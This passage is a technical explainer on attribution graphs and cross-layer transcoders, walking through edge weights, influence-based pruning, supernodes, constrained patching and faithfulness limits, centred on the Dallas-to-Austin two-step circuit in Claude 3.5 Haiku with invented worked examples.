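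Because of this simplification, the graph shows which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after another "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show that the model attends to "Sally" because the word follows "Aunt". Likewise, a graph of the Dallas example can show information moving from "Dallas" to "is" without showing why the attention heads at "is" selected "Dallas".

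### Nodes and edge weights

The attribution graph represents the local replacement model with four types of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one token of the prompt | no | yes |
| Feature | one active feature at one token position | yes | yes |
| Error | MLP output that the features fail to reproduce, at one layer and position | no | yes |
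| Output | one candidate for the next token | yes | no |

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features. If one feature keeps another inactive by suppressing it, the graph won't show this unless researchers add the inactive feature themselves.

In graphs built with Neuronpedia's library, the output nodes are normally the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to reach 95% of the probability. For each of these tokens, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) subtracts the average unembedding vector of all tokens from the token's own. An edge into "Austin" then measures how much a node favours "Austin" over an average token, leaving out any effect that applies equally to every token.

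The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is:

$$E_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two features. "Virtual" means that the original model contains no such number. Researchers calculate it from the decoder vectors of the source, the encoder vector of the target and the paths between them:

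$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t}\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs over the layers to which the source writes before the target reads. The matrix *J* describes what happens to a vector between the source's position and the target's. If both are at the same position, the vector can stay in the residual stream. Leaving aside the rescaling, this part of the virtual weight is the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors, which is large when they point in similar directions. If the features are at different positions, the vector has to pass through at least one attention head. Each head multiplies it by its value and output matrices and by the fixed attention weight. *J* adds up all these routes. A Dallas feature at the word "Dallas" can therefore have a direct edge to an output feature at "is", even though the information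 moves through an attention head.

The incoming edges of a feature sum to its pre-activation, $h_t$:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s\to t}$$

The vector that the target reads from the residual stream is a sum of the embeddings, the features' contributions and the error terms, some of which have passed through attention heads. The target's encoder takes a weighted sum of this vector's entries, which can be computed separately for each part and then added up. Each part's result gives the strength of one edge. The calculation is the same for embedding and error nodes, except that there is no activation to multiply by.

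If a Texas feature has a pre-activation of 6, the graph divides the full 6 among the nodes that contribute to it. Contributions can be negative. If the total exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature passes it on to later nodes as its activation.

Earlier methods either switched off features one at a time, which requires a forward pass for each, or estimated their effects from gradients, which is faster but less accurate. In the local replacement model, a single backward pass from a target gives the exact weight of every edge leading into it. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two to build a graph for a model with 14 billion parameters, tracing back from at most 7,500 features. But the weights are exact only for the local replacement model, and they can misrepresent the original model if the transcoder has learned the wrong features.

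Error nodes add another kind of uncertainty. They affect later nodes as other sources do, but have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards stops at one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input.

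### A worked example

A small graph modelled on the Dallas question shows how these calculations fit together. Its numbers are all invented, and it has one feature for each concept, no error nodes and no negative edges.

The features for "Dallas", "state" and "capital" have activations of 5, 2 and 4. "Dallas" connects to the "Texas" feature with a weight of 1, and "state" connects to it with a weight of 0.5. "Capital" connects with a weight of 1.5 to "say a capital", a feature that promotes the names of capitals. The output feature "say Austin" receives input from "Texas" and "say a capital", each with a weight of 0.5, and directly from "Dallas" with a weight of 0.2.

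| Feature | Pre-activation | Threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 6 | 2 | 6 |
| "say a capital" | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 2 | 6 |
| "say Austin" | 6 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 7 | 4.5 | 7 |

The three edges into "say Austin" have weights of 3, 3 and 1. The two edges with weight 3 complete the two-step route, in which Texas and the request for a capital combine to give Austin. The edge with weight 1 is a shortcut from Dallas that bypasses Texas.

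Switching off a feature means setting its activation to zero and recalculating everything that comes after it:

| Switched off | Texas | "say a capital" | Input to "say Austin" | "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
| Dallas | 0 | 6 | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 |
| Texas | 0 | 6 | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Capital | 6 | 0 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 0 |

"Say Austin" becomes inactive each time because its input drops below its threshold of 4.5. When Dallas is switched off, Texas also becomes inactive, because the input of 1 it still receives from "state" is below its threshold of 2. Switching off "state" has much less effect. It reduces Texas to 5 and the input to "say Austin" to 6.5, still well above the threshold.

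Of the three experiments, only turning off Texas helps show whether the model relies on two steps or a shortcut. A model that went straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would also need both inputs, so turning off either one doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Turning off Texas leaves the shortcut from Dallas intact, but the shortcut's contribution of 1 is too small to make up for the loss.

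This result depends on the threshold, which the graph doesn't show. If "say Austin" had a threshold of 3.5 instead of 4.5, every activation and edge would be the same, because its pre-activation of 7 exceeds both values. But without Texas, the remaining input of 4 would now be enough to keep "say Austin" active. Two networks with identical attribution graphs on a prompt can therefore respond differently to the same experiment. This is one reason researchers follow up a graph with interventions on the original model.

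### Influence and pruning

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, and most of these edges hardly affect the output. Dunefsky and colleagues simplified their graphs by working backwards from one feature and keeping only the largest contributions at each step. This can discard a node that contributes little through any single edge but a lot through many paths together. Ameisen and colleagues instead score each node by its influence along all paths.

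Each edge weight is first replaced with its absolute value and divided by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. The results form a matrix *A* (unrelated to the attention pattern), with a row for each target and a column for each source. In the worked example, the row for "say Austin" has 3/7 for Texas, 3/7 for "say a capital" and 1/7 for Dallas. The row for Texas has 5/6 for Dallas and 1/6 for "state", and the row for "say a capital" has 1 for "capital".

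The strength of a path is the product of its edges. *A* itself contains all paths of one step, $A^2$ contains all paths of two steps, and so on. Adding them up gives the indirect influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The second form follows because multiplying $(I-A)$ by $(I+A+A^2+\cdots)$ cancels every term except *I*. The series always ends because edges only run forward through the network, so no path can be infinitely long. In the worked example, it ends after $A^2$.

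Dallas influences "say Austin" by two paths. The path through Texas has a strength of 5/6 × 3/7 = 5/14 and the direct path has a strength of 1/7, so the total influence of Dallas is 1/2. "Capital" has an influence of 3/7 and "state" has 1/14. Together with Dallas, they account for all the influence on "say Austin".

For a real prompt, the researchers calculate each node's influence on every output node and average the results, giving more weight to more probable tokens. They then prune the graph, first keeping the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. Next, they score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and describe the choice as arbitrary. Pruning typically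 leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

Hanna and Ameisen keep the smallest set of top nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence. In the worked example, this rule would remove "state", because the other four source features account for 25/14 of the total 26/14, or 96%. In the pruned graph, "Dallas" alone would appear to activate Texas, although the word "state" also contributes. A node missing from a published graph may therefore still have played a small part.

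Influence ranks nodes, but its values don't predict the results of experiments. In the worked example, Dallas has an influence of 1/2, but switching it off turns "say Austin" off completely. Even before the threshold applies, the input drops by more than half, from 7 to 3, because Texas also turns off and the contribution from "state" that passes through it is lost. Absolute values also remove the sign of an edge, so a feature that pushes strongly against "Austin" could rank high too.

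The same matrix can also be used to measure how much of the computation the features explain. Only embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so all influence on the output starts at one or the other. The replacement score is the share that starts at the embeddings. A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for nodes whose input comes mostly from features and embeddings, even if a path further back leads to an error node.

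The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the cross-layer graph has a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a graph built from per-layer transcoders. Their completeness scores are almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Cross-layer features therefore help most with tracing an unbroken path back to the prompt, which is what the question about Dallas and Texas requires.

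Completeness can also measure how much pruning loses, if pruned nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default of 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and many of them seem to do much the same thing, partly because features tend to be more specific than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew larger. A model that uses one general idea of Texas might likewise have dozens of Texas features, each active in somewhat different texts.

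Researchers group related nodes into supernodes by hand. In one example, the 18-layer model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they differ in the capitalisation and context they respond to. For this prompt, only the fact that the word begins with D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

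Researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Depending on the prompt, they might group features that are active on similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. In general, they want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members, with more weight given to members that get a larger share of their input from outside their own supernode.

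Grouping features makes the graph much easier to understand, but it involves judgement. Someone who expects a Texas step may be quicker to group scattered features under the label "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues limit this risk by fixing their labels and groups before they measure the effects of any intervention. This prevents them from adjusting a group to fit the results, but their expectations may still have influenced how they formed it.

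Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form groups automatically, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Later work has made some progress. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that have similar inputs and similar effects on the output, and avoids combining features that push the output in opposite directions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model reads short descriptions of the features and sorts them into groups. Patel and colleagues put the cost at about five cents for a heavily pruned graph, which would take a researcher one or two hours to annotate by hand.

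Patel and colleagues tested their method on 100 two-hop questions about capitals, using Gemma-2-2B and per-layer transcoders. It formed a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. They checked the other three by hand and found that two had suitable features the method had missed, while the third had none. The language model that grouped the features was also given the prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers, so it could have inferred an intermediate step such as Texas from those. This makes the 97 groups weaker evidence than labels from someone who did not know the question. But the language model could only group features that had survived pruning, so in nearly every case the graph did contain features that fit the intermediate step.

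## The Dallas-to-Austin circuit and the experiments on it

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features on the Dallas prompt into six supernodes. Three correspond to words in the prompt, one stands for Texas, and two promote particular outputs.

| Supernode | Features in it | Input from | Raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | features for the city | the prompt | Texas, "say Austin" |
| "state" | features for states in general | the prompt | Texas |
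| "capital" | features for the word and the concept | the prompt | "say a capital" |
| Texas | features for various Texas topics | "Dallas", "state" | "say Austin", the output "Austin" |
| "say a capital" | features that promote names of capitals | "capital" | "say Austin", the output "Austin" |
| "say Austin" | features that promote the token "Austin" | Texas, "say a capital", "Dallas" | the output "Austin" |

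The invented network in the worked example has almost the same layout as the real graph. The main difference is that in the real graph, Texas and "say a capital" also have edges directly to the output.

### Two branches and a shortcut

The graph has two main branches. In one, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, the "state" features activate the Texas features. In the other, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas features alone would support "Houston" as well as "Austin", and the "say a capital" features alone would support any capital. Together they favour "Austin", partly through direct edges to the output and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.

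The features within each group are quite varied. One feature in the "capital" group responds to words for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The Texas group contains the law-and-government feature and one for phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". The legal side of the law-and-government feature has little to do with this prompt, though Lindsey and colleagues note that it could matter a lot on a different one.

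A shortcut edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues compare this arrangement to a "coherent feedforward loop", a common pattern in biological systems. In such a loop, a source affects a target both directly and through an intermediate, and the two effects have the same sign. Here, both routes from "Dallas" increase the activation of "say Austin".

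One feature in the late layers is active when "Austin" is the likely next token, but it lowers the logit for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often see features like this. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of the features' exact role.

For this paper, the researchers tagged some nodes of interest so that an extra pruning step would keep them in the published graph. A node's presence in the graph therefore does not prove that it ranked among the most influential.

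From the graph, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the replacement model performs multi-hop reasoning, because its choice of "Austin" depends on a chain of intermediate steps. Drawing also on the experiments described below, they conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku itself performs "genuine two-step reasoning internally", which coexists with shortcut reasoning. Both routes operate in the same forward pass and contribute to the same answer. The researchers call their case studies existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They don't claim that the model answers every two-hop question this way.

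### The prompt without "state"

Joshua Batson, who wrote the paper with Lindsey and colleagues, presented the Dallas example in a lecture at Stanford in 2025. A listener asked whether simple statistics could explain the answer, since "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together on the internet. Batson replied that "Houston" also occurs with "Dallas" in the training data, but the model doesn't say "Houston", so it must also be using the word "capital".

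He added that the model might need only those two words. Some edges in the graph were "pretty weak", and the model also answers "Austin" to the ungrammatical prompt "the capital of Dallas is". He didn't say which edges he meant, but the one from "state" to Texas seems likely, because this shorter prompt leaves out "state".

Biran and colleagues' screen for shortcuts would exclude the Dallas prompt, because the model can answer it without the first relation, "state containing".

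But failing the screen doesn't show that the model skips Texas. In the graph, most of the input to the Texas features comes from "Dallas", so they could still be active without the word "state".

### Constrained patching

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's paths by changing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and measuring the effects on other groups and on the answer.

The original model has no transcoder features that researchers could switch off. They can, however, change what its MLP layers output, by adding or subtracting the vectors that the features would contribute. In the notation used for transcoders, multiplying the activations of a group of features *S* by a factor *M* changes the output of MLP layer ℓ to:

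$$\tilde{m}^{\ell} = m^{\ell} + (M-1)\sum_{i\in S} z_i\,W_{dec,i}^{\ell_i\to\ell}$$

Here $m^{\ell}$ is the layer's normal output on this prompt and $\ell_i$ is the layer at which feature *i* reads. Setting *M* = 1 changes nothing, *M* = 0 removes the group's contribution, and *M* = −1 replaces it with its negative. To inject a feature that isn't active on the prompt, researchers choose an activation for it and add the corresponding vectors.

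Cross-layer features write to many layers, so the researchers also have to decide where to make the change. They use a method that Ameisen and colleagues call constrained patching:

1. They run the model on the unchanged prompt and record its activity.
2. They choose an intervention layer and calculate the changed MLP outputs for the layers up to and including it.
3. They run the model again and hold these MLP outputs at the calculated values. The layers after the intervention layer respond freely, using the model's own neurons. The attention patterns stay as they were in the first run.

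Calculating the changes in advance prevents double counting. Suppose a Dallas feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the activity in layer 2 may help cause the activity in layer 3. If researchers subtracted the feature's vectors at both layers during a normal run, layer 3 would receive the direct reduction and also respond to the reduction in layer 2. The excess reduction could become large over many layers.

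The disadvantage is that changes have no knock-on effects up to the intervention layer. If the researchers change a layer 1 feature and choose layer 5 as the intervention layer, a feature in layer 3 may respond. But the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 are already fixed, so most or all of the effects of that response are lost. Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features at each step and so captures these effects. They consider it less suitable for testing individual edges, because errors build up as it repeatedly converts the model's activity into features and back.

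The choice of intervention layer affects the result. If the layer is too early, much of what the features write remains unchanged. If it is too late, few layers are left to be affected. In their acronym example, which the model completes with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the features that turn "Analytics" into part of the acronym start at layer 13 and can't change if the intervention also covers their layers.

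The researchers usually try several intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for testing whether an effect exists, but it makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

### Why the researchers use negative values

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features in the Dallas experiments by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activations. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of multiples "somewhat ad-hoc". They often found that setting features to zero was not enough to change the model's predictions meaningfully.

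The researchers suspect that the features play the expected role, but that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. For example, some of the model's representation of Texas might lie in the error terms, which the intervention doesn't change. Batson gave a similar reason when discussing a medical example, in which the researchers turned a group of features down by twice the amount they had been on. He said such overcorrection is often necessary for the full effect, "probably because there's redundant mechanisms".

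The strength needed for a clear effect also depends on the group. In the acronym example, the group that promotes the letter A in the right position contains one feature, while the group for D contains six. Suppressing the A group with a factor of −1 had a minor effect on the answer, but a factor of −5 had a clear effect.

Negative values make the results harder to interpret, because a feature's activation is never negative in normal operation. A Texas feature at −1 times its usual value not only stops supporting "Austin" but also suppresses it, which no Texas feature does through the same connection on ordinary text.

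The worked example shows the difference. Multiplying the activation of Texas by different factors gives these results for the two thresholds considered earlier, with the inputs from Texas, "say a capital" and the Dallas shortcut in that order:

| Factor for Texas | Input to "say Austin" | Active with a threshold of 4.5? | Active with a threshold of 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | yes | yes |
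| 0 | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | no | yes |
| −1 | −3 + 3 + 1 = 1 | no | no |

With the lower threshold, "say Austin" stays active without the Texas features, but multiplying their activations by −1 turns it off. A strongly negative intervention that removes "Austin" therefore shows that the Texas features can influence the answer, but the model might still have answered "Austin" without them.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the general procedure with a diagram based on the Dallas prompt. The diagram shows an intervention of −2× and an activation of 21%. These numbers are well known, but they are labeled as illustrative and are not results.

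### Effects that are guaranteed

Some agreement between the graph and the experiments follows from the method. Suppose feature A activates feature B. Ameisen and colleagues say that when they suppress A, they get a reduction in B "for free". The edge from A to B gives the calculated contribution of A's output to B's input, with attention held constant, and suppressing A removes or reverses that same contribution. If the intervention layer is the layer where B reads its input, the result has to match the graph.

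The useful result is whether the change reaches C and the token. After the intervention layer, the original model can differ from the graph in two ways. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect that the graph predicts. Or an indirect effect, such as A's effect on C through B, may not exist in the original model, because the replacement model can reproduce the original's activity through different steps.

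For the Dallas prompt, a drop in the "Texas" group after suppressing "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence, because a direct edge connects the two groups. A drop in "say Austin" is more informative, since it could come from the change in "Texas". But "Dallas" also has a direct edge to "say Austin", so part of this drop might be automatic too.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's outputs. Outputs are easy to interpret, and the researchers say these artefacts of the method don't affect them. If the model names a different city, anyone can see the change without relying on a feature's label.

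### Suppressing one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn, and the main effects matched the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of the Texas features and the features that depend on them, including "say Austin", but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals instead of Austin.

Suppressing the "capital" features made "say a capital" and "say Austin" less active but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" itself made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

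These results support the claim that the two branches are largely separate. One determines which place the answer relates to, and the other determines that the answer should be a capital. Disrupting the first makes the model name the capital of the wrong place, while disrupting the second stops it from naming a capital.

With "Dallas" removed, the model named other state capitals rather than just any capitals. The "state" features were still active and may have contributed to this. The "say a capital" features may also favour state capitals, since Batson described one of them as probably specific to matching states with their capitals.

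But these experiments can't show that the model uses Texas as a step. As in the worked example, suppressing either word would also change the output of a model that went straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", and the Texas features might be active only by association. Suppressing "Dallas" also weakens both the two-step route and the shortcut, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

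### Replacing Texas with another place

A more specific test is to replace the intermediate Texas step with another state and leave the prompt unchanged. If the answer depends on that step, the model should name the other state's capital.

To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The graph for this prompt had the same structure as the Dallas one, with Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in place of Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". When the researchers then suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

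They repeated the procedure with features from four other prompts, changing "state" to "province", "country" or "empire" where necessary:

| The source prompt asks about | Features that replace Texas | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the state containing Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| the state containing Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| the province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
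| the country containing Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| the empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

In each case, the prompt still contained the word "Dallas" and still asked about a state.

The swaps are stronger evidence than the suppression experiments because they predict a particular answer. Disrupting a network can make it fail in many ways, and nearly all of them would produce an answer other than "Austin". Far fewer would produce "Sacramento" from California features and "Atlanta" from Georgia features. Batson noted in his lecture that the swaps don't produce gibberish. He took this as a sign that the researchers had found something abstract they could manipulate, and said it was unclear how a model that relied only on statistics about neighbouring words would allow this.

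The results also suggest that the second step can work with inputs from outside the prompt. The "capital" branch was the same in all five swaps, and the answer changed with the place the researchers inserted. The model could be computing the answer or retrieving a stored one for each place, since both would fit these results.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the researchers grouped the features. They injected the California features, not the "say Sacramento" features, so they did not directly insert the ones they had labelled as promoting the answer. But the boundary between such groups can be unclear. For example, one "say Austin" feature is also active on passages about central Texas. If some of the California features also strongly promoted "Sacramento", the swap would partly insert the answer along with the state.

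The swaps show that changing the intermediate place can change the answer, but they don't measure how much the Texas step and the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" each contribute when the model runs normally. The researchers suppressed the Texas features, which itself reduces support for "Austin", and added features that support a different answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that when they add a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. A strong enough injection could override the shortcut even if it normally provides much of the support for "Austin".

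The swaps that required larger injections all inserted a place that was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may "fit" less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt. One possible reason is that the other active features, such as those for "state", promote the capitals of US states more than a city like Victoria.

A few more invented numbers can illustrate this in the worked example. Suppose "say Sacramento" has a threshold of 4.5 and receives input from California and "say a capital", each with a weight of 0.5. "Say a capital" has an activation of 6 and contributes 3, so California's activation must be above 3 to reach the threshold. Now suppose "say Victoria" has the same threshold and the same weight from British Columbia, but a weight of only 0.25 from "say a capital". "Say a capital" then contributes only 1.5, so British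 Columbia's activation must be above 6, twice the level required for California. If something like this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Dallas circuit can use many kinds of place as its intermediate step but is partly specialised for US states.

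## Whether the traced circuit is the model's own

The Dallas graph describes the local replacement model, which matches all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity on the prompt. But two networks can produce the same activity by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order in different ways. The problem is more serious for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, because an autoencoder only describes what a layer's activity contains, while a transcoder replaces the layer's computation, possibly with a different one.

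Olah demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two neurons per number are enough:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on this layer normally learns the same two features for each number. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole output for it. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it needs only one active feature for this input, while the ordinary solution needs three. The transcoder has therefore memorised an output that the original layer computes.

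The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer changes only its first output, while the memorising feature becomes more active and raises all three. Olah removed this feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He describes the note as very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses.

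Ameisen and colleagues similarly define mechanistic faithfulness as the extent to which the local replacement model and the original model respond alike to perturbations (deliberate changes to their internal activity).

### How well the graphs predict perturbations

In one test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. They compared these changes with each feature's influence in the graph, which they also use for pruning. The two had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse.

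The agreement is good, but the test was lenient in two ways. It ignored the sign of the effects, so a feature that suppressed another could count as a success even if the graph showed it activating that feature. The researchers also used constrained patching, which makes some direct effects agree with the graph automatically.

In a similar test on the model's output, a feature's influence along all paths predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation alone. The indirect paths in the graph therefore contain useful information about the original model.

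A more demanding test compares the two models' whole internal states. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the 18-layer model and its local replacement, held attention patterns fixed in both, and measured the change's effect on activity at each later layer, relative to an unchanged run. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects in the two models was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 would be an exact match. Two arrows of equal length, 37 degrees apart, would give both figures.

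The match got worse over later layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect this is partly because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation denominators fixed, while the original model recalculates them after a change.

Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activity better, but they were slightly less faithful in direction and had larger errors in size. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful circuit.

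These results are a reason for caution about the Dallas graph, because its two-step route runs through several groups of features before reaching the output. They also come from the 18-layer model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has almost twice the reconstruction error. The interventions on Haiku are more direct evidence about this prompt, but they test only a few coarse predictions. Ameisen and colleagues say that an ideal graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

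*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests another check: comparing how transcoders perform on the original model's activity and on activity that already contains errors from earlier replaced layers. If the transcoders copied each layer's computation exactly, the results would be similar in both cases. The paper also reports that a method based on the model's own weights gives a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than cross-layer or per-layer transcoders, though it notes that part of the advantage may come from a different training objective.

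### What the graphs leave out

Even a faithful graph can be incomplete. On the "telephone" prompt, the cross-layer graph has a replacement score of 0.61, which means that 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The score measures how much of the computation the features cover, not whether they reproduce the model's own steps. A transcoder that had memorised an input perfectly would have no error on it, even if its steps differed from the model's.

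Frozen attention can hide the most important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. The researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option and confirmed by intervention that they matter, but they could only guess how these features direct the model's attention.

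The Dallas graph has a similar gap, and the interventions don't fill it, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

Features that stay inactive can matter too. In a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises names, researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and found "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. These features don't appear in a graph for a question about Jordan because his name keeps them inactive.

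Feature labels are another source of error. For addition of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 possible problems, and they found that they had mislabelled some features. For example, they had thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can check a Texas feature against every relevant text.

General features can also have gaps. Researchers have found that very specific features sometimes take over part of a general feature's role, which can leave something like a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A Texas feature could have similar exceptions, so the features in a group labelled "Texas" may differ between prompts about Texas.

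The six groups in the Dallas diagram are a further simplification. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether such diagrams are sufficient to explain the output, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features. For example, when the prompt is an addition problem, many features just represent that the text is about maths.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They publish successful cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even in these they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The success of the Dallas example therefore gives little evidence of how often Claude 3.5 Haiku answers two-hop questions this way. An unclear graph on another prompt would not show that the model skips the intermediate step.

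### How cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

Training a transcoder to match the model at every layer limits how far its computation can diverge from the model's. Olah points out that two sorting algorithms would probably have to be the same if they matched after every computational step. Cross-layer transcoders relax this constraint because an early feature can write directly to the output of a much later layer, so it can predict the result of several steps without reproducing them.

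*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

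If a and b differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results with a single neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but it used only eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false.

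The transcoder had turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. In its circuit, the inputs connected separately to the intermediate values and to the answer, but the intermediate values did not connect to the answer. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features took the intermediate values as input, as the original neuron does.

A perturbation would reveal the difference. In the first row of the table, setting *e* to 0 after the first layer makes the original network's answer ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. If the cross-layer transcoder's unused second-layer features stayed inactive, its answer would still be 1, because a first-layer feature had already written that answer.

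The sparsity penalty makes this kind of solution cheap. A feature that is already active can write to another layer at little extra cost, while a new feature for the second step adds its own penalty. The penalty for an active feature is λ tanh(*c*‖*W*‖*z*), where ‖*W*‖ is the combined length of its decoder vectors. Suppose that *c* and the activation *z* are both 1 and that each decoder vector has length 1:

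| How the transcoder represents two steps | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, each writing to one layer | 2 × tanh(1) | 1.52λ |
| One early feature writing to both layers | tanh(√2) | 0.89λ |

The combined length of two decoder vectors is √2 rather than 2, and tanh also levels off, so the single feature is much cheaper.

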